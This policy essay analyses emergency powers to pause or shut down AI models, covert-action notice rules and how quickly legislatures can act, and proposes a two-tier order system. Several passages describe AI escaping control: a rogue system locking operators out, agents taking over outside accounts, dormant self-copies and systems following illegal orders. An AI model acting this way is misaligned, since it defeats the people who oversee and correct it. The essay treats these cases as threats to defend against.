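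If the rules never require a company to build a way of slowing its model, an official who wants to slow it in an emergency may only be able to shut it down. The bill tells the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but it doesn't repeat this for emergency orders. The requirement that an order be proportionate may partly make up for this. It would be safer to require companies to build tools less drastic than a shutdown, and to require the Secretary to ask about hospitals and utilities before giving an order.

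The bill does better on preserving evidence. A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry, the records of what the system has been doing, as soon as practicable. The saved weights let the company restart the model if the alarm was false, and the telemetry lets investigators find out whether it was. The duty to preserve the weights also appears to rule out an order to delete the model. The company must also notify users as far as it can, which gives a hospital, for example, some chance to switch to a backup.

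The bill does not clearly rule out government custody of a model's weights. An emergency order "may include" the four actions that companies must be able to take, and a government lawyer could argue that this wording permits other actions too. The bill also doesn't specify who may hold the preserved weights, who may use them, or when the duty to keep them ends. Congress could resolve this by limiting orders to the four actions and requiring the weights to stay with the developer under seal, so that nobody runs the model without permission.

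The text also sets no end date for an emergency order. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime, and the request fails if the Secretary does not reply within five days. The system therefore stays switched off if the Secretary does nothing, whereas an expiry clause would end the order by default.

California is considering a more layered arrangement. On November 18, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that companies develop containment protocols for shutting down their models, that those protocols be verified, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts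 an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut them down, and the deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

Making the order depend on a refusal is a useful limit that the federal bill lacks. It protects a company that is already dealing with the problem, and an official who wants to harass a company would first have to get it to refuse something. However, a company may be willing to act but unable to, as when OpenAI's agents were using accounts at other firms in July, and an immediate shutdown is too strong a remedy for many incidents. These recommendations are not yet law, so the legislature can still add milder orders and an expiry clause.

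O'Grady objects to any compulsory shutdown tool, calling it a backdoor that attackers will try to use. The worry is reasonable, although under the federal bill, companies would keep the tool themselves and the government would not get a remote switch. The risk of attack is another reason to prefer reversible actions. An attacker who forges an order to pause a model can disrupt service briefly, but could destroy years of work if the system also accepted orders to delete the weights. Companies should therefore not build a remote command for deletion.

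### When a reversible order is not enough

A pause may not stop some systems. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and locked its operators out by changing the passwords on its own servers. An order to pause the model would then be useless, but the operators could still disconnect the building or cut its power, and later reverse either step.

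Emergencies are harder to handle when nobody can pause the system. Investigators may find a stolen copy on a criminal's computer abroad and have only ten minutes to access it. Erasing the copy may be their only option, and a mistake could destroy an innocent company's data. Or a system may have left dormant copies on thousands of machines, and some owners may have to wipe theirs without a backup. A law that allowed only reversible measures would fail in these cases, so the law needs some way to approve irreversible ones.

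Officials can sometimes make a destructive act reversible. Before wiping a data centre, they could store an encrypted copy of the model's weights on an offline disk and give half of the key to a court and half to the developer. If the alarm proves false, the court and the developer can combine their halves to restore the model. The disk would be a target for thieves, so this method suits a model with a suspected fault better than one that can design weapons.

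A pause can also have lasting political effects. Suppose that an opposition party uses a model to translate its campaign material and answer voters' questions, and the government pauses that model on the Sunday before a Tuesday election. Restoring the model on Wednesday would not give the party back the last days of its campaign. A three-day pause far from an election would matter far less. A law could therefore require that, during the month before a national election, orders affecting public communication expire after six hours unless another institution agrees to extend them. The official could still act at once if a real attack came during that month.

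Effects abroad may also last. Two days after the June order, Kohli (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, described how a model that businesses worldwide had built their work on had disappeared overnight, and linked this to the case for countries having their own AI. O'Grady expects foreign governments to hesitate before using American agents that Washington can switch off. These are opinion pieces, so they show that some people drew this lesson but not how many customers left. If the loss of trust raised the harm from a pause from 1 unit to 3, the official would need a 3 per cent chance of danger instead of 1 per cent. That is still a low threshold for one order, but the added harm strengthens the case against repeated orders.

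A list written today may leave out an action that officials later need. In July, one useful step was to cancel passwords and accounts that the agents had taken over at companies other than OpenAI. A law that dealt only with the developer's own model would not have covered this step. Gruetzemacher's list of early measures includes using other AI systems as a countermeasure, which few legislators would think to regulate. Open wording such as "may include" solves this problem, but it lets officials claim that almost anything is on the list.

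### A two-tier rule

A legislature could deal with most of these objections by dividing the orders into two tiers. In the first tier, one named official could slow a model, suspend accounts, pause a model while preserving its weights, or isolate a data centre. Each order would take effect immediately and expire after 24 hours.

The second tier would require the consent of another institution, such as a court or an independent commission whose members the official cannot dismiss. It would cover deletion, custody of weights, and any extension beyond the first day. It would also cover cutting the power if the site serves a hospital or a utility, because a patient could die during the outage and restoring power would not undo that. Actions that the law does not list would also need consent, so that officials could respond to something new without deciding alone what the law allows.

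The first tier makes the delay in the second tolerable. If a judge needs two hours to consider an order to delete a model, the model can be paused and its connections closed in the meantime. The delay does little harm as long as the pause holds. It becomes dangerous only when the pause is failing or nobody has the system under control, as with the stolen copy that investigators can reach for only ten minutes.

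For those cases the law could let the second institution give conditional consent in advance. Investigators hunting a stolen model could get permission to erase any copy whose digital fingerprint matches the original, before they know where they will find it. This works like a search warrant and leaves them only the match to check in the ten minutes. Advance consent would not help with an irreversible step that nobody had foreseen. A legislature has to choose between forbidding such a step until the second institution consents and letting one official take it alone. Waiting for consent may mean failing to stop a real emergency, and letting one official act gives a dishonest one a reason to call every emergency unforeseen. Requiring consent seems the better risk if the second institution has several people on call who can each give it, because a reversible order would rarely fail in a way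 that nobody had planned for.

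## Secret action: covert action findings and notice to intelligence committees

Investigators who have permission to erase a stolen AI model from a server abroad must also keep the thief from learning of the operation in advance. American law on covert action lets a president act in secret but normally requires that someone outside the executive branch know. This law could be a template for handling AI emergencies, though it fits some of them badly.

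### When secrecy helps

Secrecy is most justified when an opponent could react to what is disclosed. If a thief hears that investigators have found a stolen trillion-byte model on a rented server, the thief can immediately start moving it, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection would transfer it in about 2.2 hours. Likewise, if an out-of-control system can read the news, announcing which networks the authorities will cut would give it time to copy itself elsewhere.

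An unpatched flaw is a more limited reason for secrecy. If an AI system escaped through a weakness in common software, publishing the details before a fix exists would help other attackers. But if attackers are already using the flaw, the owners of vulnerable machines need to know enough to disconnect them. A government can usually name the product without explaining how the attack works.

Fear of panic is the weakest reason for secrecy. A rumour that an AI system has broken into banks could make people rush to withdraw their money, so officials may be right to stay silent for a few hours while engineers check whether it is true. After that, people need the facts to protect themselves. Officials who want to hide a mistake can also claim to be preventing panic, and outsiders would struggle to prove them wrong.

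| Reason | What has to stay secret | When the reason ends |
|---|---|---|
| A thief holds stolen weights | That investigators have found the copy | When the copy is gone or the thief has moved it |
| A system out of control can read the news | Which networks the authorities will cut | When they have cut them |
| Software has an unpatched flaw | How the attack works | When users have had time to install a fix |
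| People may panic | Reports that nobody has confirmed | When officials know whether they are true |

None of these reasons justifies keeping secrets from a few trusted legislators. They also don't justify hiding an ordinary shutdown order, because the company has to read the order and its customers will notice within minutes that the model has stopped.

Secrecy can also keep other developers from discovering similar incidents. Anthropic found its three break-ins in July 2026 because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its records. If the government had classified OpenAI's incident, Anthropic's victims might still not know. A government that keeps an incident secret should therefore at least warn other developers privately.

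### What the covert action statute requires

The main law is 50 U.S.C. 3093, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*. It defines covert action as U.S. government activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without its role becoming apparent or publicly acknowledged.

Before authorising a covert action, the president must determine that it is necessary to support "identifiable foreign policy objectives" and is important to national security. The president records this determination in a document called a covert action finding. Unlike Eisenhower's nuclear instructions, which let commanders decide alone, the statute gives the decision to the president and mentions no deputy.

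The finding must be in writing. If there is no time to write one, someone must record the president's decision in writing when it is made, and the full finding must follow within 48 hours. This deadline applies only to writing the finding and does not set when Congress must be told.

Apart from that allowance, a finding cannot approve anything an agency has already done. It also cannot authorise a breach of the Constitution or any federal statute.

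In each finding, the president must name every agency that will pay for the action or take a significant part in it, and state whether outsiders, such as a private company or a foreign government, will do so. A neighbouring section of the code forbids spending federal money on a covert action before the president has issued a finding, so an official who is asked to pay for one has a legal reason to ask whether a finding exists.

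The president must then report the finding in writing to the House and Senate intelligence committees as soon as possible and before the action starts. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may tell only the Gang of Eight, which consists of the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee, the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate.

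A president who limits notice in this way must give the eight members a written reason. The other committee members learn that a finding exists and get a general description of it. Within 180 days, the president must either let all committee members see the finding or give the eight a new statement of reasons. The White House must also record whom it told and when.

If the president gives no advance notice of a covert action, the statute requires the president to "fully inform" the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* points out that a president who skips advance notice apparently can no longer limit the later notice to the eight members of Congress and has to inform the full committees. This gives presidents a useful incentive to notify the eight in advance.

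Congress must also hear about significant changes to an approved action, so an operation against one server could not lawfully grow into a campaign against a country's data centres without further notice. The statute also forbids covert action intended to influence "United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media". This ban matters most for preventing a power seizure, but it depends on intent, which is hard to prove.

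A covert operation does not need Congress's approval. Senator Howard Baker successfully pushed for a provision making this clear when Congress created the notice rules in 1980. The president may go ahead even if all eight members object. Notice can therefore be very quick, but its value depends on what members can do with the information.

### Iran-Contra and the reforms of 1991

The Gang of Eight grew out of a failed mission in April 1980, when President Carter sent a military force to free American hostages in Iran without telling the intelligence committees in advance. The law then required the executive to report CIA operations to as many as eight committees, and Carter feared a leak. According to the Congressional Research Service, most members reportedly understood his decision. But Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, thought it showed distrust, and suggested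 that future presidents tell a smaller group so that at least somebody would know. Congress adopted the idea that year.

Within a few years, the Reagan administration withheld a covert action even from the smaller group. Officials secretly sold arms to Iran, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon, and used some of the profits to support the Contras, rebels in Nicaragua whom Congress had refused to arm. In November 1985 the CIA helped with a missile shipment before there was any finding. Reagan then signed one meant to approve the shipment retroactively, and the national security adviser, John Poindexter, later testified that he had torn up the signed copy. In a new finding in January 1986, Reagan directed the CIA not to tell Congress. The committees learned of the arms sales only after a Lebanese magazine exposed them in November 1986.

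Several rules in today's statute answer particular parts of this affair. Congress added them in 1991:

- Findings must be in writing, because officials had relied on oral approval.
- They cannot approve past actions, as Reagan's first finding had tried to do.
- They must name the agencies and disclose the use of outsiders, because White House staff had run much of the operation with private arms dealers.

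Congress did not settle how long a president may delay notice. The members who negotiated the final text wrote that "timely" notice meant within a few days. President George H. W. Bush replied that he expected to meet that standard but might claim a constitutional right to wait longer. Robert Gates, Bush's nominee to head the CIA, said he would consider resigning if a delay lasted more than a few days.

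Notice "within a few days" is too late for some AI emergencies. The break-in at Hugging Face was over in about two days, so a president who secretly responded to a similar attack could give notice within that time and still tell Congress only after everything was over.

The affair shows that notice rules do little to stop a president who is willing to break them and whose staff go along. The administration hid the arms sales for more than a year. The rules were still of some use, because Congress's law requiring notice made that secrecy a large part of the scandal.

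### What informed members could do

Gang of Eight briefings have caused disputes even when presidents gave them. The best-known dispute concerned President George W. Bush's secret surveillance programme. The White House briefed only a few members of Congress on it, much as it would for a sensitive covert action, although the programme was not a covert action because its purpose was to gather intelligence.

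In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller sent Vice President Cheney a handwritten letter saying that he could not fully evaluate the surveillance programme without staff or lawyers. He kept a sealed copy and released it in December 2005, after the press had revealed the surveillance. The letter proved that he had objected, but it had changed nothing in more than two years. In January 2006 Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained to Bush that members in these briefings could not take notes, consult their lawyers or talk to committee colleagues.

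Private objections sometimes work. Peter Hoekstra, a Republican who had led the House committee, said he complained to Bush at least once and got a policy changed. The eight members could also urge the committees not to refill the CIA reserve that usually funds the start of covert actions, which Congress replenishes each year. They would first have to tell the committees why, and the threat takes months to have any effect, so it might restrain a two-year operation but not one that ends within hours.

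In 2009 the House committee tried to stop the president from deciding who gets briefed. The Obama administration threatened a veto, and in 2010 Congress settled for smaller changes, including a requirement for written reasons and the 180-day rule. The sponsors of the 1980 law had expected the eight to decide when to tell the full committees, but the committees' rules do not seem to provide a procedure for this. A 2013 Congressional Research Service report still listed as open questions whether the eight had ever made that decision and whether presidents had used limited notice only for the most sensitive operations, so outsiders cannot really tell how well the system works.

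### Deeks's proposal for national security AI

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, has proposed using the covert action statute as a model for a law on the government's own use of AI. Deeks is concerned in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (2023) that a military or intelligence agency that deploys a badly designed system could start a conflict or provoke other countries into retaliating.

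The proposed law would cover only tools that create a significant risk to life, or would seriously damage foreign or military relations if someone revealed them. Examples are systems that could start an armed conflict or use force on their own, and systems whose output leads directly to a decision to detain someone. Before an agency used such a tool, the president would sign an "AI Determination" that did five things:

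1. Describe the tool briefly.
2. Determine that its use is necessary for national security.
3. Name the agencies that may use it.
4. Conclude that the use is lawful.
5. Conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks.

Congressional committees would learn of the determination within a short time, then receive continuing reports on the tool's use, including significant failures. If getting the president's signature proved too slow, Cabinet members could sign instead. Deeks expects the requirement to make senior officials and lawyers debate the risks before an agency deploys a tool.

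The 2025 book *The Double Black Box* develops the idea. The title refers to AI systems that even their users cannot fully explain, working inside a government that keeps its reasons secret. *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) reports that the book also proposes banning AI from nuclear command and control and requiring notice of certain AI decisions, similar to the notice the War Powers Resolution requires for the use of troops. In a 2026 lecture, Deeks argued that agreeing on procedures is generally easier than agreeing on what the government may do (Handrinos, 2026, *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*).

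So far the executive has mostly written its own rules, and they can change quickly. An October 2024 presidential memorandum required agencies to list their high-impact AI systems every year, and Patel suggested publishing summaries of the lists. In June 2026, the White House replaced that memorandum with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum requires agencies to respect civil liberties and the law, but it provides for a classified annex, has agencies report certain exceptions to White House officials, and does not mention Congress.

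Deeks did not design the proposal for orders to stop a dangerous AI system, so using it for emergencies would extend it. In one respect, it suits emergencies better than routine military use. Patel objects that notice rules are built for separate, identifiable actions, whereas a military AI system may run all day and influence thousands of decisions. Erasing a stolen model or cutting a network is a single act with a time and target that officials can record. But the proposal also depends on officials debating a tool before they use it. For emergencies, most of that debate would have to take place when Congress writes the law.

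### What an AI emergency finding could contain

A law for secret emergency action could require a one-page finding, on a form that lawyers have prepared in advance. It would state:

- the facts that meet the law's trigger, the sources for them, and what is still uncertain;
- the exact target, the permitted action, and when the permission expires;
- every agency and company that will take part;
- what has to stay secret, from whom, and until when;
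- whether the government will keep using the same model itself;
- whom the White House has told, and at what time.

The question about the government's own use is less obvious than the others. Under the June 2026 memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The military has good reasons for this, but it means a model could disappear from public use while the government's copy keeps running. Such exclusive access could help someone seize power, so Congress should know about it from the start.

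An invented case shows how a finding might work. Thieves have copied a developer's newest model to a rented server in a country whose government will not help. The law requires a judge's consent to erase the copy, because erasure is irreversible.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 2:00 a.m. | The developer reports that a large file has left its network. The named official orders it to close the outside connection for 24 hours. |
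| 3:00 a.m. | A network provider confirms the transfer. The official privately warns other developers about the method. |
| 5:00 a.m. | An intelligence agency finds the copy, which is not yet running. Lawyers begin filling in the form and alert the duty judge. |
| 6:00 a.m. | The president approves the operation orally, and an aide writes down the decision and the time. |
| 6:10 a.m. | The Gang of Eight receive the record on secure devices and join a call with a technical adviser. |
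| 6:30 a.m. | A member asks who else uses the server. The agency discovers that it also holds a clinic's appointment system, and changes the plan so that it erases only the model's files. |
| 6:45 a.m. | The judge consents to erasing files that match the model's digital fingerprint. |
| 7:00 a.m. | The operation begins. It takes 20 minutes. |
| Noon | The president signs the full finding, 42 hours before the deadline. |
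| Wednesday, 2:00 a.m. | The order to the developer expires. The developer keeps the connection closed while it repairs its network. |
| Thursday, 6:00 a.m. | The full intelligence committees receive the finding. |
| The next Tuesday | The government announces the theft and the operation without revealing how it got in. |

The agency's team needed from 6:00 to 7:00 to prepare, so neither the notice nor the judge delayed it. If the team had been ready at 6:10, waiting for the judge would have delayed it by 35 minutes. That might matter, because a thief with a ten-gigabit connection could move the model in about 13 minutes. The lawyers could have avoided most of the delay by sending the judge a draft at 5:00 instead of just an alert.

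The member's question at 6:30 shows what notice can achieve without a veto. The agency was focused on the thief, and someone with a different job noticed the clinic. The president could have ignored the question, but a record would then have shown that the White House knew.

The procedure should also make it harder to invent a theft. Suppose the president wants to destroy an exiled opposition group's files and falsely claims that the server storing them holds a stolen model. The president would have to deceive or recruit the developer, which knows whether a large file left its network. The law could therefore let any of the eight members call the developer's security chief directly. The call might take five minutes, and members would no longer depend entirely on the executive for the facts.

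### Would eight more people cause a leak?

A president may argue that each extra person makes a leak more likely. This is true, but each addition raises the risk by a smaller proportion when many people already know. Suppose that 200 officials and company employees know about the operation, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing it before it ends. The chance of at least one leak is about 18.1 per cent. Adding the Gang of Eight raises it to 18.8 per cent, and adding about 40 committee members instead raises it to 21.3 per cent.

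These odds are invented, and some people leak more than others. But if the White House has already told 200 people, it can hardly claim that telling eight more would ruin the operation. If only ten people know, telling eight more would nearly double the risk of a leak, but only from about 1 to 1.8 per cent. Relatedly, the negotiators of the 1991 law said they expected the executive to restrict knowledge just as strictly within its own ranks.

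### Orders at home and operations by the military

The covert action statute would cover only part of the invented case. If the CIA erased the copy abroad and the government meant to hide its role, the president would need a finding. The order to the American developer at 2 a.m. would not be a covert action, because its direct effect is at home and the company knows who gave it. The definition also excludes traditional law enforcement. Congress would therefore have to write a new rule for secret domestic orders.

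Secrecy at home also creates a danger that matters less abroad. A government could order a company to switch off a model and forbid it to say why, as Britain's proposed power over suppliers would allow. The company could then be unable to warn its customers or defend its reputation. A law that permits such gag orders should let the company speak immediately to its lawyers, a court and the intelligence committees, and the orders should expire after a few days unless a judge extends them.

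The ban on influencing American politics also needs stronger wording for domestic orders. An official who stops a model that voters use could say the purpose was security. Deeks's version would forbid uses of AI that are intended to influence American politics or have a high likelihood of doing so. The "high likelihood" test may be too broad for emergency orders, since stopping any popular model close to an election might affect public debate. A law could instead require a judge's consent for orders that are highly likely to influence American politics.

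Military operations are a larger gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) explains that under a 2018 law, secret military operations in cyberspace can count as "traditional military activity", which needs no covert action finding. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours of certain sensitive cyber operations against a foreign state or terrorist group. If its hackers erased the stolen model and the thieves were ordinary criminals, Congress might hear of it only in a quarterly briefing.

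Congress made this change partly to speed up operations. The members who negotiated it complained that the executive had "squandered years" debating whether such operations needed a finding. This is evidence that the finding system can cause delay, although much of the time apparently went into deciding which rules applied. An AI emergency law could avoid that debate by requiring the same one-page finding whichever agency carries out the operation.

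### Can the committees judge what they hear?

Prompt notice to the intelligence committees is of little use if nobody who receives it understands the evidence. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks lists thin staffing and limited expertise among the obstacles to congressional oversight, and proposes a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence with permanent staff. Patel doubts that members and their aides could evaluate detailed information about AI systems even if they received it.

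Reviewing an emergency finding takes less expertise than reviewing a complicated military system. Members would mainly need to ask whether two independent sources confirm the theft, who else uses the server, and what happens if the agency is wrong, but they would need someone who can tell a model's weights from an ordinary backup. Congress could keep two or three cleared engineers on call for the eight to consult. This would also address Harman's complaint about briefings without advisers.

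Expert advisers cannot help if the executive stops sending information. *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) reports that lawmakers twice briefly stopped receiving intelligence reports from the office of the director of national intelligence, first after the American intervention in Iran in June 2025 and again after the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026. The account relies on two unnamed people and concerns intelligence reports, not covert action findings, but if it is right, the information stopped when lawmakers most needed it.

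On October 4, 2026, President Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which reports to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force has 120 days from October 15 to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that its leaders have warned companies that "delayed notification" of incidents will not be tolerated, and that one leader is to build an early-warning system. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, writes that the task force is concentrating on using current law.

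This arrangement could speed up a response, because the same official would see both the companies' warnings and the intelligence on foreign thieves. It does not make the task force's work covert, and these accounts don't describe any power for the task force to shut systems down. But the covert action statute makes the director, along with the heads of the agencies involved, responsible for keeping the committees informed. In a secret AI emergency, the official coordinating the response could therefore decide much of what Congress hears about it, which is another reason to let members call the developer themselves.

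### If the president's party controls both committees

The Gang of Eight includes two majority members and two minority members from each chamber, so each of the two parties normally holds four of the eight seats, whichever wins the election. A president can therefore hardly inform the whole group without informing the opposition party.

The two sides do not have equal power, though, because the majority chairs the committees, and the chairs usually decide whether to hold hearings or demand documents. The statute also sends the signed copy of a finding to the two chairs, so if the president's party controls both chambers, both copies go to the president's allies. *After Good Faith* (Curlee, 2026) notes that Democrats won both chambers in the elections of November 3, 2026. Trump's opponents will therefore chair both intelligence committees from January 2027. But a law on emergency powers has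 to work after the next election too, when one party may again control the White House and Congress.

Congress could address this by letting any three of the eight send a finding to the full committees immediately, and giving signed copies to the senior minority members as well as the chairs. Each party has four of the eight seats, so the opposition could send a finding if three of its four members agreed. The president would lose some control over how many people know, but only after three senior legislators had decided the matter was serious enough to share. Those legislators still could not stop the operation, and a full committee could stop it only by persuading the president or getting Congress to act.

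## Whether legislatures can act fast enough

Congress has acted on some emergencies in an afternoon and left others running for decades. How fast a legislature must move depends on which of four tasks it is doing:

- **Passing a standing law beforehand.** Members can spend a year on this, provided that they finish before the first emergency.
- **Authorising action during the event.** The vote may have to come within hours, before an AI system spreads out of reach.
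- **Approving action afterwards.** This can wait for days or weeks if the official's first order was mild and reversible.
- **Ending the emergency.** A late vote does limited harm if the government is honest, but every day may matter if a president is using the emergency to seize power.

### The speed record

| Law | What prompted it | Introduced | Passed both houses | Became law | Days from event to law |
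|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization for Use of Military Force (US) | Attacks of September 11, 2001 | September 14 | September 14 | September 18 | 7 |
| USA PATRIOT Act (US) | The same attacks | October 23 | October 25 | October 26 | 45 |
| Prevention of Terrorism Act (UK) | Birmingham pub bombings, November 21, 1974 | November 27 | November 29 | November 29 | 8 |
| Coronavirus Act (UK) | WHO declares a pandemic, March 11, 2020 | March 19 | March 25 | March 25 | 14 |
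| CARES Act (US) | The same pandemic | March 19 | March 27 | March 27 | 16 |

The 2001 authorization let the president use force against those responsible for the attacks, while the CARES Act spent about $2 trillion on economic relief. But all of these laws took at least a week to enact after the event, which is far too slow for a theft of model weights that takes two hours.

Legislatures can go faster when the question is simple. In 1941 President Roosevelt signed a declaration of war on Japan about 27 hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor began. On Saturday, April 12, 2025, the British Parliament met during its Easter recess and by that evening had enacted a law letting ministers direct British Steel, whose Chinese owner was preparing to close its blast furnaces. The British law is probably the closest precedent for an emergency law about one company's machines, though ministers had been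 negotiating with the owner for weeks.

A legislature that took even a day to act would have been too slow for the 13-hour spread at Hugging Face. If a system spread for a week, a vote during that week could still help, but a government can't rely on getting that much warning.

### What members missed

Laws passed quickly often contain provisions that few members have examined. In October 2001, a House committee unanimously approved a compromise version of the PATRIOT Act, which expanded government surveillance powers. House leaders replaced it overnight with a different text, and members voted on the new text the same day. Before the final vote, congressional offices closed because of letters containing anthrax, so many members and aides could not get to their desks.

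Congress put expiry dates on 16 provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two was section 215, which the government secretly used to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. A leak exposed this in 2013. Because section 215 was due to expire in 2015, Congress had to vote on it again, and it banned the bulk collection. The expiry date took 14 years to have this effect, but without it the programme's defenders could have blocked a vote.

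British MPs had even less time. The Prevention of Terrorism Act 1974 banned the IRA and let police hold terrorism suspects for up to seven days without charge. The Commons debated it overnight and passed it without a formal vote. It was due to expire after six months unless Parliament renewed it, but successive versions stayed in force until 2001. The Coronavirus Act 2020 went through all its Commons stages in a day. In its first year, prosecutors reviewed charges brought under its rules on potentially infectious people and found that every one was wrong.

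An oversight in the CARES Act cost money. A few weeks after the law passed, Congress's tax analysts estimated that about 43,000 people with incomes above $1 million would get most of that year's benefit from one of its tax changes.

A few days of negotiation can still improve a law. In September 2001 the White House asked for authority to pre-empt any future terrorism, and congressional leaders limited it to those responsible for the attacks and anyone who harboured them. But they set no end date, and later presidents used the authority against groups such as Somalia's al-Shabaab, which did not exist in 2001.

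Officials could move fast partly because they had drafts ready. The PATRIOT Act included ideas that the Justice Department had previously failed to get through Congress, and the Coronavirus Act built on a draft bill for a flu pandemic. If officials are going to write an AI emergency law in advance, it would be better for legislators to see and debate it before anyone is frightened.

### South Korea, December 2024

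Ending an emergency can be much quicker than legislating, because members need only vote yes or no. South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 10:27 p.m. on December 3, 2024. Thai PBS World's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul* records that at 10:40 the main opposition party called for an emergency session. At 1:02 a.m., all 190 members present, out of the National Assembly's 300, voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it at 4:30 a.m.

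South Korea's constitution made a quick end to martial law possible because it requires the president to lift martial law when a majority of parliament demands it (Fortune, *South Korea president abandons martial law*, 2024). Parliament has only one chamber, and the president cannot veto its demand. The opposition also had enough votes, since 172 of the 190 votes came from opposition members and 18 from Yoon's party, according to Radio Pakistan's *Martial law lifted South Korea after parliament votes*.

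Members also had to get into the building. Yoon's declaration banned the Assembly's activities, and police blocked the entrances. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, live-streamed himself climbing the fence (JURIST, *South Korea constitutional court confirms impeachment of president Yoon Suk Yeol*, 2025), so the mobile networks were evidently still working. DW reported that other members pushed past soldiers and that staff barricaded the chamber.

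The Constitutional Court later found that Yoon had ordered troops to break down the door and pull members out before enough had gathered to vote. In the verdict that removed him from office, available in English as Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, the judges credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively.

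The vote would have failed if the police had kept out 40 more members, because a majority was 151. Cutting the mobile networks might have kept that many out, and so might guards who obeyed without hesitation. The second possibility is one reason to worry about AI systems that follow illegal orders. The case shows that a legislature can end an emergency within three hours when it has the legal power, a hostile majority and members close by, although this one also needed soldiers who were reluctant to carry out their orders.

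South Korea has since tried to depend less on luck. A law of July 2025 bars troops and police from entering the Assembly without the Speaker's approval, according to International IDEA's *Government revises martial law rules to limit executive overreach* (2025). A proposed constitutional amendment would have gone further, ending martial law unless parliament approved it within 48 hours, according to Kim and Shim's *South Korea parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law* (2026). A president would then no longer have gained by keeping members out of the chamber, because martial law would have lapsed if they could not vote to approve it.

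The amendment failed in May 2026 because Yoon's former party boycotted the vote. Only 178 members attended, fewer than the 191 needed to pass it (Son, 2026, *Constitutional amendment on martial law powers fails in South Korea*). In July the new Speaker proposed preparing another amendment in 2027 (Ryu and Choi, 2026, *Korea's national assembly speaker proposes constitutional amendment on martial law*).

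### Approving an action afterwards

On March 6, 1933, two days after taking office, President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the United States without waiting for Congress to approve it. He wanted to stop panicking customers from emptying the banks, and he relied on a doubtful reading of a First World War law. Congress met on March 9 and passed a bill that approved what he had done and set rules for reopening the banks. The House debated it for 40 minutes, with hardly any copies to read, and Roosevelt signed it that evening.

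The bank closure worked, but the vote was a weak check because, by the time members met, rejecting the president's action would have thrown the banks back into chaos. A legislature reviewing an AI shutdown could more freely reject the first order if it was small, such as pausing one model, since doing so would not cause a second crisis.

In 1973, Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto to try to require its approval for military action that a president had already started. A president who sends forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours. The president is then supposed to withdraw them within 60 days of the report unless Congress authorises the operation, but can take another 30 days if the troops need them to leave safely.

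Presidents have avoided these time limits by disputing when they apply. In 1999 American forces bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, and President Clinton's lawyers argued that Congress had authorised the campaign by funding it. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air operations in Libya did not amount to "hostilities". No court has forced a president to withdraw troops because the 60-day limit had passed.

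An AI shutdown law could avoid most of this dispute by measuring its time limit from the time written on the order. The limit would also be easier to enforce, because a company could turn its model back on without permission once the order expired, whereas troops stay in the field until the president recalls them. Sixty days would be far too long, though, since a month's suspension could leave a company too far behind to compete.

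American states have also experimented with letting governors act first and seek legislative approval later. In 2021, after a year of pandemic orders, legislators in 45 states proposed more than 300 measures to limit what governors could do alone in an emergency, according to Reason. The Maine Wire (2021) praised Kansas, where a governor could act for 15 days before needing the legislature's agreement. The legislature could then grant one 30-day extension, and a state council could add another 30 days by unanimous vote.

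Weiss (2021), in *Binding the Bound*, criticised laws that let legislators only end the whole emergency or leave every decision to the governor, and proposed a fast-track procedure for approving the governor's policies instead. This would suit AI emergencies well, because members might want to keep a dangerous model switched off but refuse to let the government take custody of its weights. If their only alternative were to end the emergency, many would probably accept the custody to keep the model off.

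Schwab (2026), in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, argues that most of the states' reforms are "structural disablements" that paralyse governors in a crisis. Schwab distinguishes these from constraints that hold governors accountable but still let them respond. By that test, a rule that ends an order after two weeks unless the legislature votes to extend it is easier to defend than one that forbids the governor to act until the legislature has met.

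### Why Congress struggles to end an emergency

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency continues as long as the president renews it each year and Congress does not end it. Congress could originally end an emergency by majority vote, but it lost that power because of INS v. Chadha (1983), a Supreme Court case about a student's deportation.

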